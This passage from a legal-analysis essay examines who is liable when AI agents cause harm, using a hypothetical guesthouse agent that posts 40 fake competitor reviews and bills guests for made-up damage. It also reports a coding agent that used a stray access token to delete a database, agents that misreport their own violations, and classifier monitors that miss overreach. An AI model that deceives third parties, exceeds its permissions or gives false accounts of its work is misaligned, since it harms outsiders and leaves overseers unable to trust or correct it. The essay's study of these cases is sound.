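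Dalley was writing about human agents, but the argument seems at least as strong for software because software, unlike a human agent, can't pay for any of the harm it does. If the principal doesn't pay, the victim usually bears the loss.

In this theory, the benefit is the advantage of having an agent, not the profit from a particular act. If the 40 reviews had hurt the rival without bringing the owner any guests, the owner would still owe the rival for its losses. Keeping the $12,000 doesn't increase that debt, though returning it doesn't cancel the rest. Even the owner in hospital would have to pay, because the choice that matters is starting the agent on Monday.

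Dalley anticipates the objection that using an agent is too remote from the harm to count as its cause, and answers that the principal changed the normal state of affairs by sending someone else to deal with the world. A more serious weakness is that the theory depends so much on foreseeability. Published tests make it foreseeable that agents will sometimes cheat, but a court could still decide that the owner of a small hotel had no reason to expect false reviews of a competitor.

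### Giving money back without blame

The law of unjust enrichment can require an innocent person to return money. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), a partner in a London law firm took money from its client account and gambled it away at the Playboy Club. Although the club did not know the money was stolen, the House of Lords ordered it to repay its net winnings from him, roughly £150,000, because the money belonged to the firm and the club had given nothing of legal value for it.

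The club did not have to repay every pound he had bet. It had paid out his winnings in good faith, and the judges recognized a defense for innocent recipients who have changed their position so that full repayment would be unfair. The defense isn't available to someone who spends the money knowing why the claimant is entitled to it. Even an innocent recipient who spends the money doesn't always qualify, since they might have spent the same amount anyway.

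This law works well for the 30 guests whom the agent billed $400 each for imaginary damage, because they paid by mistake and got nothing in return. Suppose the owner comes home from hospital, sees a high bank balance before opening any letters, and spends $3,000 on a holiday they would otherwise have skipped. The owner could probably keep that $3,000 and would have to return the other $9,000. If they had spent it on the electricity bill, they would owe the full $12,000, because they had to pay that bill anyway. If they booked the holiday after reading a guest's complaint, they would probably owe the full amount too, because American law denies the defense to people who knew or had reason to know about the claim.

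The competitor has a weaker claim. Unjust enrichment generally requires that the defendant received a benefit at the claimant's expense, and that there is some reason why keeping it is unjust. The owner's $12,000 came from guests who paid for rooms and used them. The competitor never paid the owner anything, and losing customers to someone is not usually the same as transferring money to them.

### Taking away the profits of a wrong

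The rival could instead ask for disgorgement, an order to give up a gain regardless of what the victim lost. It usually requires a wrong. The American Law Institute's restatement of restitution law, published in 2011, allows such a claim against a person who profits from conscious interference with someone's legally protected interests, even if somebody else did the interfering. If a desk clerk had written the reviews, the rival could use that rule against an owner who knew nothing. The rule may not reach reviews written by an AI agent, because it is doubtful that software can consciously interfere with anything.

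The Lanham Act, the false advertising statute, avoids this difficulty. A court can award a successful plaintiff its losses and the defendant's profits, subject to general principles of fairness. To establish those profits, the plaintiff has to prove only the defendant's sales, and the defendant must then prove any costs it wants to deduct.

In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), factories making handbags for Fossil had used counterfeit Romag magnetic snaps. A jury found that Fossil had acted with callous disregard for Romag's rights but had not infringed its trademark willfully. The US Supreme Court held that Romag did not have to prove willfulness to recover profits, but that a defendant's state of mind was still highly important. Fossil was in a similar position to the guesthouse owner because it profited from something its suppliers did without being told to. A judge following *Romag*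 could order the owner in hospital to give up the $12,000 but might well refuse. The judge would have much less reason to refuse if the owner had ignored the complaint.

### Undoing a mistaken click

Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law on electronic contracts, lets a person undo a deal only if they don't keep its benefit. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, covers individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. For example, a traveler who types 11 nights instead of 1 on a hotel's booking page may be able to cancel if the page gave no chance to prevent or correct the error.

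The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* applies only if the traveler, on discovering the mistake, promptly tells the other side, takes reasonable steps to return anything received, and has not used or received any benefit from it. A traveler who notices the mistake on the second day and stays all 11 nights can't use the section.

These conditions are a sensible model for an owner who discovers what an agent has done, but the section doesn't help that owner. It covers errors that a human being makes with another party's software, so it doesn't apply when an owner's own agent orders 200 towels by mistake. It doesn't apply to the false reviews either, because they aren't a transaction with the rival. For cases outside the section, the Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 333/10* refers to other law, including the law of mistake, and to any contract between the parties.

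### *Quoine v. B2C2*

A windfall can also come from software that worked as its owner designed it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had changed some passwords in April 2017 and forgotten to update the program that fetched outside prices. The program stopped placing new orders. As existing orders ran out, the exchange's system classified two traders as unable to cover loans they had taken in the currency ether, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

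B2C2's trading program had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used a default of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Early the next morning, B2C2's director emailed the exchange, Quoine, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued to get the bitcoin back.

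The majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. The majority considered only what B2C2's director, who had designed the program, knew before the trades, so what he realized the next morning did not affect the decision. Quoine's unjust enrichment argument also failed, because B2C2's gain came from valid contracts and so was not unjust.

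Lord Mance, in dissent, thought that a court could intervene because of what B2C2 did after discovering the mistake, namely its "behaviour in seeking to retain the benefit of the mistake". B2C2 had realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and reversing the trades would have cost it only a windfall. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges, but B2C2 did not rely on those sales as a reason to let the trades stand.

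The majority's approach has the advantage of certainty. The traders had agreed to let algorithms make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Mance replied that people could avoid most of the law of mistake by writing better contracts, but courts still give relief to people who haven't. His view is more persuasive where, as here, the error was obvious and easy to reverse.

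The majority's reasoning gives the guesthouse owner little protection against the rival, because the rival never agreed to accept whatever the owner's agent did. But even Mance relied on the mistake, and on B2C2's insistence on keeping the proceeds once it knew of the mistake. He would not have made B2C2 return the bitcoin merely because it had profited.

### Do innocent beneficiaries owe the victim anything?

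Philosophers disagree about whether people who profit from a wrong owe the victim anything if they did nothing wrong themselves. Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that they can, even if they could not have avoided the benefit. He reasons that someone who sincerely condemns an injustice should want its effects undone, and that keeping a share of the proceeds while the victim goes without means not taking the injustice seriously. The duty is limited to what they gained, so it would not leave them worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

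Avia Pasternak's *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014) is mainly about people who could refuse a benefit but accept it. The owner in hospital benefits involuntarily until they come home and read the complaint. After that they are choosing to keep the money, which makes their moral position worse.

Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), consider only beneficiaries who neither committed the wrong nor colluded in it. The moral question is easy if the beneficiary can simply return the gain to its owner, and harder if they can't. Goodin argued in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013) that people may have to give up gains from wrongdoing even when nobody can return them to the original victims.

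The strongest objection is that this makes innocent people pay for their luck. In a 1975 example from Robert Fullinwider, a man pays a crew to repave his driveway, but an enemy secretly changes the instructions, and the crew repaves his neighbor's driveway while the neighbor is on vacation. Fullinwider thought it would be generous of the neighbor to pay for the work, but that he had no duty to do so.

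In the guesthouse story, the owner of a third guesthouse is in a similar position. Some of the guests the reviews drove away booked there, which might have brought in an extra $5,000. The owner had no agent and posted nothing. If benefiting were enough to create a debt, this owner would owe the rival $5,000, and few people would accept that. Butt could reply that the owner does owe it and that there are only practical reasons not to enforce the debt. But the third guesthouse would also gain if a storm blew the roof off a competitor, and it is not obvious why its owner should owe more when the competitor's loss comes from false reviews.

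The objection is much weaker against the agent's owner, who started the agent, chose its goal and could have limited what it could do. Dalley notes that writers disagree about whether receiving a benefit is enough to create a duty to pay for it or whether the person must have asked for it. The owner asked for more bookings, though not for lies, and so has a connection to the harm that the third guesthouse lacks. Most of the moral case against the owner depends on that connection rather than on the money.

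### The missing $18,000

Paying the rival the whole $12,000 would still leave it $18,000 short, or $13,000 short if the third guesthouse also gave up its $5,000. Only a rule that makes somebody pay for the rival's loss can cover the rest.

The gain can also be larger than the loss. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), Edwards ran tours of a Kentucky cave whose only entrance was on his land, although about a third of the cave lay under his neighbor Lee's land. Lee could not get into his part, so he lost almost nothing from the tours. The court still awarded his estate a share of the profits. Similarly, if an agent copied the rival's photographs, the owner might earn thousands from them without taking any customers from the rival.

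A victim will therefore usually prefer whichever amount is larger. The rival in the review case would want its $30,000 in damages and should not get the owner's $12,000 as well, since both payments would be for the same lost business. The owner's profit becomes more useful if the rival can't prove how much it lost, which is common when the missing customers never contacted it.

### Gains that nobody can hand back

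Money is relatively easy to trace, and courts have used similar methods to trace digital assets. The Singapore Court of Appeal describes a Canadian case in which a company meant to send an investor its own tokens but sent him more valuable ether instead. He passed the ether on to other people, and the Canadian court let the company trace and recover it.

A reputation is much harder to return. Suppose the agent's false reviews of the rival move the owner's guesthouse from the second page of a booking site to the first. The new guests enjoy their stay, and 15 of them write honest, favorable reviews. After the owner deletes the false reviews, the guesthouse still has its higher ranking, the 15 honest reviews and some returning customers. The owner can't transfer any of this to the rival, and removing the honest reviews would be unfair to the guests who wrote them.

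A court could estimate how much extra profit the better ranking will bring over the next year or so. Under the restatement on restitution, once the claimant produces a reasonable approximation, a conscious wrongdoer bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty. An owner who never knew about the reviews has a stronger argument that the estimate should be low. The court could also order the owner to publish a correction, which might do more to repair the rival's reputation than a small payment.

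Some benefits have no monetary value. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, apparently made no money from the attack. If Shambaugh guessed correctly, the operator got the interest of watching the experiment continue for those six days. A court could not make the operator give that back, and a rule that only took away gains would have left Shambaugh with nothing.

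## What logs should record, and how they change incentives

Most of the claims against the guesthouse owner depend on what the owner knew and when. The best evidence of this will usually be the records the agent's developer chose to keep. Developers generally design logs for fixing software, so even a log with everything an engineer needs may be of little use to a court.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to treat the log as the main evidence about AI agents, and suggests using it to answer four questions. Did a person set the overall goal? Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Was the act within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk line, such as affecting a third party, without asking first? In the guesthouse case, the answer to the first, second and fourth questions is yes. The reviews are an ugly but fairly direct way to increase bookings,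 since travelers who avoid the rival may book with the owner. The answer to the third depends on what access the owner gave the agent.

These questions are about the harmful act itself. Ratification and willful blindness depend on what happened afterwards, so a court would need more.

| A court's question | The record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the owner ask for? | The exact instruction, every later change and who made it, and the agent's accounts and permissions |
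| What did the agent do, and why? | The full text of anything it sent or published, the name it used, and the reason it gave at the time |
| What did the software show the owner? | A copy of each notice as it appeared on screen, with the time |
| Did the owner open it? | Whose login opened it, when, for how long, and which details they expanded |
| What did the owner do next? | Replies, new instructions, deletions and refunds, or the fact that the agent kept running |

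An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows why logs should record an agent's permissions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a coding agent deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent found an access token in an unrelated file that let it delete the data. Anyone who read only the instructions would think PocketOS had been careful. Brinsa contrasts this incident with a remark by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

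A complete log can also be hard to use. A typical entry might read "02:14:07, form submitted, OK". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can establish a legal fact only if it labels events in legally relevant terms and includes the relations between them that the fact depends on. For the reviews, the log would need to identify the form as a published review of a competitor by someone claiming to be a guest, and show whether that guest had any connection to an actual stay. Janssen predicts that logging more events without this information will help less and less. The argument is convincing, but Janssen has not yet run the planned experiment to test it on panels of experts. Even a well-labeled record can also be false.

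The agent's stated reason is worth keeping in the log, even though it may not be why the agent acted. If the log includes "a lower rating for the competitor should send guests to us", anyone who opened that entry could have seen that the user stood to gain at the competitor's expense.

### Opened but not read

Under the reasoning in *Sulyma* and *Eturas*, even a perfect log doesn't prove that the owner read it. A more detailed log can make the owner's ignorance more believable. At five seconds a line, a thousand lines would take nearly an hour and a half to read, and the 40 reviews would be only 4% of the lines.

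A record of the notices that the software displayed and the owner opened is much better evidence of what the owner knew, because it shows what the owner did. If the owner kept a notice headed "40 reviews posted" open for four minutes and expanded six of the reviews, few jurors would believe that the owner didn't know about them. That denial would be plausible if the owner had closed the notice after two seconds to look at the bookings chart. The software should therefore record how long each notice was open and what the owner expanded.

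The log also has to identify who opened the notice. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a development team whose new logging system could identify which customer organization was using the product but not which individual. At the guesthouse, such a log would not show whether the receptionist or someone else had opened the notice. Separate logins would solve this, though the team noted that tracking individuals could conflict with data privacy. Email opens are an unreliable measure because some mail programs load images automatically, which makes unopened messages look opened.

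The owner's next actions can prove that they read the notice, for example if they open it and then tell the agent to use more varied names.

Existing proposals for logs mostly concern people who actively take part in decisions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, which says logs should record who approved a security-critical action, when, and with what result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* would add transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision. An owner who stays silent approves nothing and transfers no authority, so the important thing to record is what was on their screen at the time.

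### Why an owner might prefer not to look

Companies have an incentive not to keep such records, because the records can be used against them. In *Henderson*, USA Funds' own audits of its debt collectors became important evidence against it. If USA Funds had never audited them, Henderson would have had much less evidence.

Internet companies faced the same problem in the 1990s. In 1991, a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on its service because the company neither knew nor had reason to know about it. In 1995, a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' posts, largely because Prodigy screened them. Prodigy's effort to keep its message boards clean therefore left it worse off than CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed the material on its service.

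The strength of the guesthouse owner's incentive to check the log depends on the legal claim. Ignorance is no defense to false advertising, so checking early can only help, by letting the owner stop the damage while the rival's losses are small. For trade libel, an owner who never looks may escape liability. An owner who looks and promptly repudiates the reviews should also be safe from ratification, but has spent time checking and may have to give up the money they brought in.

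Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that only half of wronged competitors complain. An owner who always checks and gives up the $12,000 gain loses $12,000 each time the agent wrongs a competitor. An owner who never checks, and gives up the gain only after a complaint, loses $6,000 on average. Taking back the gain from owners who get caught is therefore not enough to make checking worthwhile.

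There is no reason for the law to be lenient with an owner who reads about the reviews and does nothing. But the record will also make it look as if an owner knew when they opened the notice, skimmed it and missed the point. Sensible owners who fear this will stop opening notices.

### Protecting people who check and act

Congress dealt with the Prodigy problem in 1996 by passing Section 230, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Courts soon held that it also protected a service that had been told about a defamatory post and left it up. Services could now safely review posts, but the statute gave them little reason to act on what they found. A similar rule for AI agents would let the guesthouse owner ignore the rival indefinitely.

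US environmental policy is a better model. Under a 2000 Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that finds its own violation through regular audits can avoid the punitive part of a fine. It generally has to report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Similarly, a guesthouse owner who found the reviews, deleted them and told the rival within a few days could avoid punitive damages but would still have to compensate the rival for the harm.

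Evidence law already gives such owners some help. In federal court, the rival generally can't prove that the owner was at fault by showing that the owner later disabled the agent's posting. The rule doesn't cover the log, and it shouldn't. Letting owners keep the log secret would encourage some of them to check it, but the rival might then be unable to prove what happened.

This kind of protection costs little and requires no new data, but the volume of records makes it hard to define. An owner could read ten lines out of a thousand and claim to have checked. Requiring owners to read everything would not work either. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can keep up with agents' speed and scale, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a human reviewer would defeat the purpose of oversight. A workable rule would protect owners who promptly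 deal with the items the software flags, so the choice of what to flag is very important.

### When the records are missing

Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as stones of the finest quality.

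The US federal rule on lost electronic records, Rule 37(e), is more cautious. It covers information that a party should have preserved because a lawsuit had begun or was reasonably likely. If careless loss harms the other side, the judge can order a remedy for that harm. But the judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.

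An owner who deletes the log the day after receiving a complaint that threatens a lawsuit risks that presumption. If the software automatically deletes entries after 30 days and the owner forgets to turn this off, the owner has probably only been careless. The rule doesn't apply to an owner who disabled logging on the first day, because the records never existed. If Shambaugh sued, the operator's intent in deleting MJ Rathbun's virtual machine would be in question, since the operator could have had innocent reasons for shutting the experiment down completely.

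Yao would go further and treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could then draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or make them disprove the claim. For most small businesses, that party would be the developer. The proposal seems fair to a company that sells agents without logs, but harsh on a hobbyist who built one from free software.

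An adverse inference must also concern a record that would show the disputed fact. If jurors presume that the missing activity log listed 40 reviews, that establishes only what the agent did, which the rival could perhaps prove from the review site anyway. To prove that the owner knew about the reviews, the rival needs jurors to presume that the owner had opened a notice about them. Courts should therefore consider the loss of viewing records separately from the loss of the agent's activity log.

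### Who should hold the records

As Yao points out, the party most likely to face liability may also control the evidence. Leaving the log with the owner is cheap and keeps guests' messages private, but the owner can delete it. The developer could keep a copy, though it would hold a lot of private information and might be a defendant itself. Still, the developer would like to prove that the owner ignored a warning, while the owner would like to prove that the product behaved badly, so each has a reason to keep records the other might prefer to lose.

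An independent company could hold the records instead, but this would cost more and add another risk of leaks. *Traccia* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that removes sensitive information before records leave the user's system. It also attaches a hash, a short code calculated from a text. Altering the text changes the code. If a third party stored only the hashes and times, it would learn almost nothing about the guests, but a court could check whether the owner had edited the log or removed entries. The hashes could not restore a deleted log, so courts would still need adverse inferences.

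Redaction can also destroy evidence. A privacy filter would probably hide the name "Martin" in a fake review, but that name shows the review is false, because there was no such guest. The owner would need to keep the unredacted version.

The labor involved is one reason to make developers responsible for building logs. *Engaged AI Governance* reports that setting up its system took about 32 person-hours. A developer can spread that work over thousands of customers, but it would be unreasonable to expect each guesthouse to do it.

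*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers activity logs, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers, which indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. An identifier on each review would show the review site that software had posted it, and might help the rival trace it to the owner. But an agent posing as a guest would probably omit the identifier, and Perplexity chose not to identify its shopping assistant to Amazon. Sites would need ways to detect unidentified agents. The paper also discusses privacy and the concentration of power, which is a serious concern if a few companies can watch what millions of people's agents do.

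### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records should help identify risks and major changes, and help the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer (the organization using it) monitor the system.

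Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organizational chart is not proof of oversight. A company needs a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervening, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

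None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

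Most everyday agents will remain outside the rules. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, but one that promotes a guesthouse, shops for its user or fixes open-source code generally would not. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, though, draft Commission guidance would bring general-purpose agentic platforms within the high-risk duties unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A developer could therefore avoid the logging duty partly through careful wording.

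The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. *Right to History* (2026) adds that Article 12 assumes a central provider, but that when an agent runs on a personal computer, the user may be the only one who controls its log. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have had no duty to keep any logs.

Where the Act does apply, it would only moderately help someone in the rival's position. Article 12 specifies log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and doesn't require a record of which notices a person opened. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act has no terms for the steps an agent takes while working. Regulators can request logs from providers, but a private victim would have to rely on ordinary court procedures to get them. A victim who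 discovered the harm after eight months might find that the company had lawfully deleted the log.

Technical standards could fill in some of this detail, but none for logging appears to be final. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until August 20. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft's topics include events for deployers to monitor. In October, the EU published a reference to its first harmonized standard under the Act (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026), but that standard covers quality management.

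### Summaries that leave out the important part

Most owners will read the agent's summary but not its log, and Lee and colleagues found that agents' reports on their own violations are often false. If the guesthouse agent's summary leaves out the reviews, the owner doesn't know about them before the complaint, and the rival loses its best evidence that the owner knew earlier.

The agent that did the work should not decide what to report. A separate program can build the summary from the log, using fixed rules about what to put first. Yao's list of high-risk actions is a good starting point for those rules. It covers actions that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. For a small business, I would add anything the agent publishes under a name other than the owner's.

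A busy reader will see only a few of these items, so the program should group them, with one warning for all forty reviews. That warning should appear in the subject line, above the good news, and on the bookings chart, the only page this owner regularly opens. Routine messages to guests affect third parties too, but flagging every one would teach the owner to ignore warnings.

A program that can flag the reviews could presumably have blocked them, and developers should block actions that are almost always wrong. But software may detect only that the agent posted as 40 people it has no record of, not whether the reviews are false. In that case, the summary should give the owner those facts plainly and let them judge.

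### The guesthouse's records, rewritten

Instead of "form submitted, OK", the log entry for the first review would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 2:14 am |
| Instruction | "Increase bookings", entered by the owner on March 2; no later changes |
| Action | Published a one-star review of a competing guesthouse; review 1 of 40 |
| Name used | "Martin", described as a guest who stayed two nights |
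| Source | None; the agent has no record of this person or stay |
| Agent's stated reason | A lower rating for the competitor should send guests to us |
| Access used | Review-site account that the agent created |
| Notice displayed | Top of bookings chart, March 9, 8:12 am |
| Notice opened | Owner's login, March 9, 8:13 am; open for 95 seconds; three reviews expanded |
| Owner's response | None by March 16; agent still running |

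The software would fill in the last three rows as events happened. Instead of "improved our online reputation", the weekly summary would read:

> **Your agent posted 40 reviews of a competitor under other people's names**
>
> Between March 3 and March 8, the agent posted 40 one-star reviews of a competing guesthouse. Each is written as if by a guest, but the agent has no record of any of these people or their stays. All 40 are still online.
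>
> The first one begins: "Two nights here and I was covered in bedbug bites."
>
> **Delete all 40 · Stop the agent from posting · Read all 40**
>
> Bookings rose 18% this week, and the reviews may have contributed.

An owner who read this message and let the agent continue would have actual knowledge before the rival complained. An owner who saw the subject line and chose not to open the message would struggle to deny willful blindness. For the owner who went into hospital the day after starting the agent, the same records would show no logins for two months, which is much better evidence of innocence than the owner's word.

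## What a confirmation step proves

A confirmation step requires an agent to stop until a person approves its next action. If the agent had asked the guesthouse owner before posting the 40 reviews, and the owner had approved them knowing they were false, they would no longer be unrequested. The rival would not have to prove ratification and would have good evidence of the knowledge that trade libel requires. In the example of the false damage bills, an owner who knowingly approved them would have had a guilty mind before the fraud began.

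However, an approval may cover less than it seems to. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent has authority to do what the principal asked, plus whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. An assistant told to send a document overnight can choose the courier, but can't spend $150 if the limit is $100. Authority depends on how a reasonable agent would interpret the principal's words, so an owner's "yes" to "improve our online reputation" doesn't give an agent permission to invent guests.

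When a claim requires knowledge, a court has to ask what the owner actually understood. An owner who approves a clearly worded request without reading it may have authorized the reviews without knowing they were false.

Approval also can't make the act lawful. Riedl and Desai write that the principal's authority "never supersedes the law". The owner can let the agent risk the owner's money, but can't consent to anything on the rival's behalf.

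### How people answer permission prompts

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains these figures on its users:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
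| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

The 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because most prompts are probably for routine commands that deserve approval. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

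The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts. The groups differ, but the comparison suggests that a click is very weak evidence that the person understood what they were approving.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Anthropic was defending a decision to replace the prompts, so it had a reason to publish figures that make the prompts look bad. Computer commands are also hard to read, and many more people might refuse a prompt worded in plain English, such as "post a review as a guest who does not exist".

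People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of people who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

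Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it only works if somebody is watching, and the guesthouse agent posted its first review at 2:14 in the morning, when its user may not have been.

### Switching the prompts off

A developer could reply that anyone who knowingly turns off confirmation prompts has accepted the risk. The Claude Code setting that does this is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", so its users have little basis for claiming they weren't warned.

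This is a reasonable argument for making the user pay. It supports a claim that the user was careless, or perhaps reckless, but it doesn't show that they knew about a particular act. Many users are probably thinking of risks to themselves, such as losing files, and agreeing to those doesn't give them the right to accept a risk on a competitor's behalf.

Users may not understand how much they have allowed, either. Many Claude Code users had a rule letting the agent run any program written in Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent to letting it run any command, since the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, but the rule looks narrower. The guesthouse owner could make the same mistake by clicking "always allow" when the agent first asks to use a review site, expecting it to thank a guest.

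The argument from accepted risk is weaker still when the developer turns off the prompts by default, because a user who never changes the setting has accepted very little. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another default. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

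Auto mode may still be safer for the people an agent could harm. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users chose their own modes, so differences in their work might explain part of that gap.

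Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such a request "approval-shaped evidence". A judge could easily make the same mistake by treating a log full of clicks as proof of consent.

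### Deciding when to ask

Developers can make approvals more meaningful by asking for them less often. Anthropic's classifier has more than 20 default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. An agent that deals with the public also needs rules for acts that could hurt outsiders, such as billing a customer or making claims about a named business.

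Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual review when the work touches other teams. That is a good rule, because he can repair his own code but other people have to deal with what his agent sends them.

An agent should refuse some actions without asking the user to confirm them. In auto mode, for example, users can't approve sending secrets outside the company. To do it, they would have to leave the mode or run the command themselves. Posting reviews as invented guests belongs in the same category, because a prompt would only give the owner a chance to approve it.

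Prompts are more useful when the answer depends on facts the owner might know. Suppose the agent wants to publish something unflattering about the rival. "Allow website update?" would tell the owner almost nothing. A better request would describe the act, the person it might harm and an alternative:

> **Publish a post about a competitor?**
>
> The agent wants to write on your website that the guesthouse across the road "has a bedbug problem". Its only source is two anonymous reviews from 2024.
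>
> If this is untrue, the competitor could lose business and you could be liable.
>
> The agent could instead write about your new mattresses.
>
> **Publish · Write about the mattresses · Do neither**

An owner who clicks "Publish" here knows how weak the evidence is. If the claim turns out to be false, they will find it hard to deny that they took the risk deliberately.

### Silence, blanket approvals and plans

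If nobody answers a request, the agent should treat that as a no. Otherwise the owner in hospital could be counted as approving 40 reviews while unconscious. The main drawback is delay, which the developer can reduce by letting the agent take small, reversible steps. For instance, if the agent finds a double booking at midnight, it can hold a spare room and release it in the morning.

A blanket approval should have limits on time, money and the kind of act it covers. "You may answer guests' questions until Friday" gives an owner a fair idea of what will happen. MJ Rathbun's operator gave a much broader approval with "you respond, dont ask me". This shows that the operator didn't want to supervise the agent's replies, but not that they approved of an attack on Shambaugh.

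Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention when approving a plan than when approving each step. But they may reject many plans because they want different features, so the figure doesn't prove that they would notice a harmful one. A plan can also look harmless because the agent hasn't come up with the harmful act yet. The guesthouse agent's plan might have been to update the photographs, adjust the prices and improve the online reputation. It is probably best for the user to approve the plan, and for the agent to stop before doing anything that affects outsiders and wasn't in the plan.

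### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the model and the user should share an understanding of which smaller goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. This permission expires after a set time, and the model must then stop until the user confirms a new one. OpenAI also warns against asking about trivial actions, because doing so "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

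Within those limits, the model should avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user or anyone else. It may not use deception unless its instructions explicitly authorize it, so an instruction to "increase bookings" would not authorize fake reviews. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules in the August 2026 update. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update, on October 29, partly about human intent and oversight.

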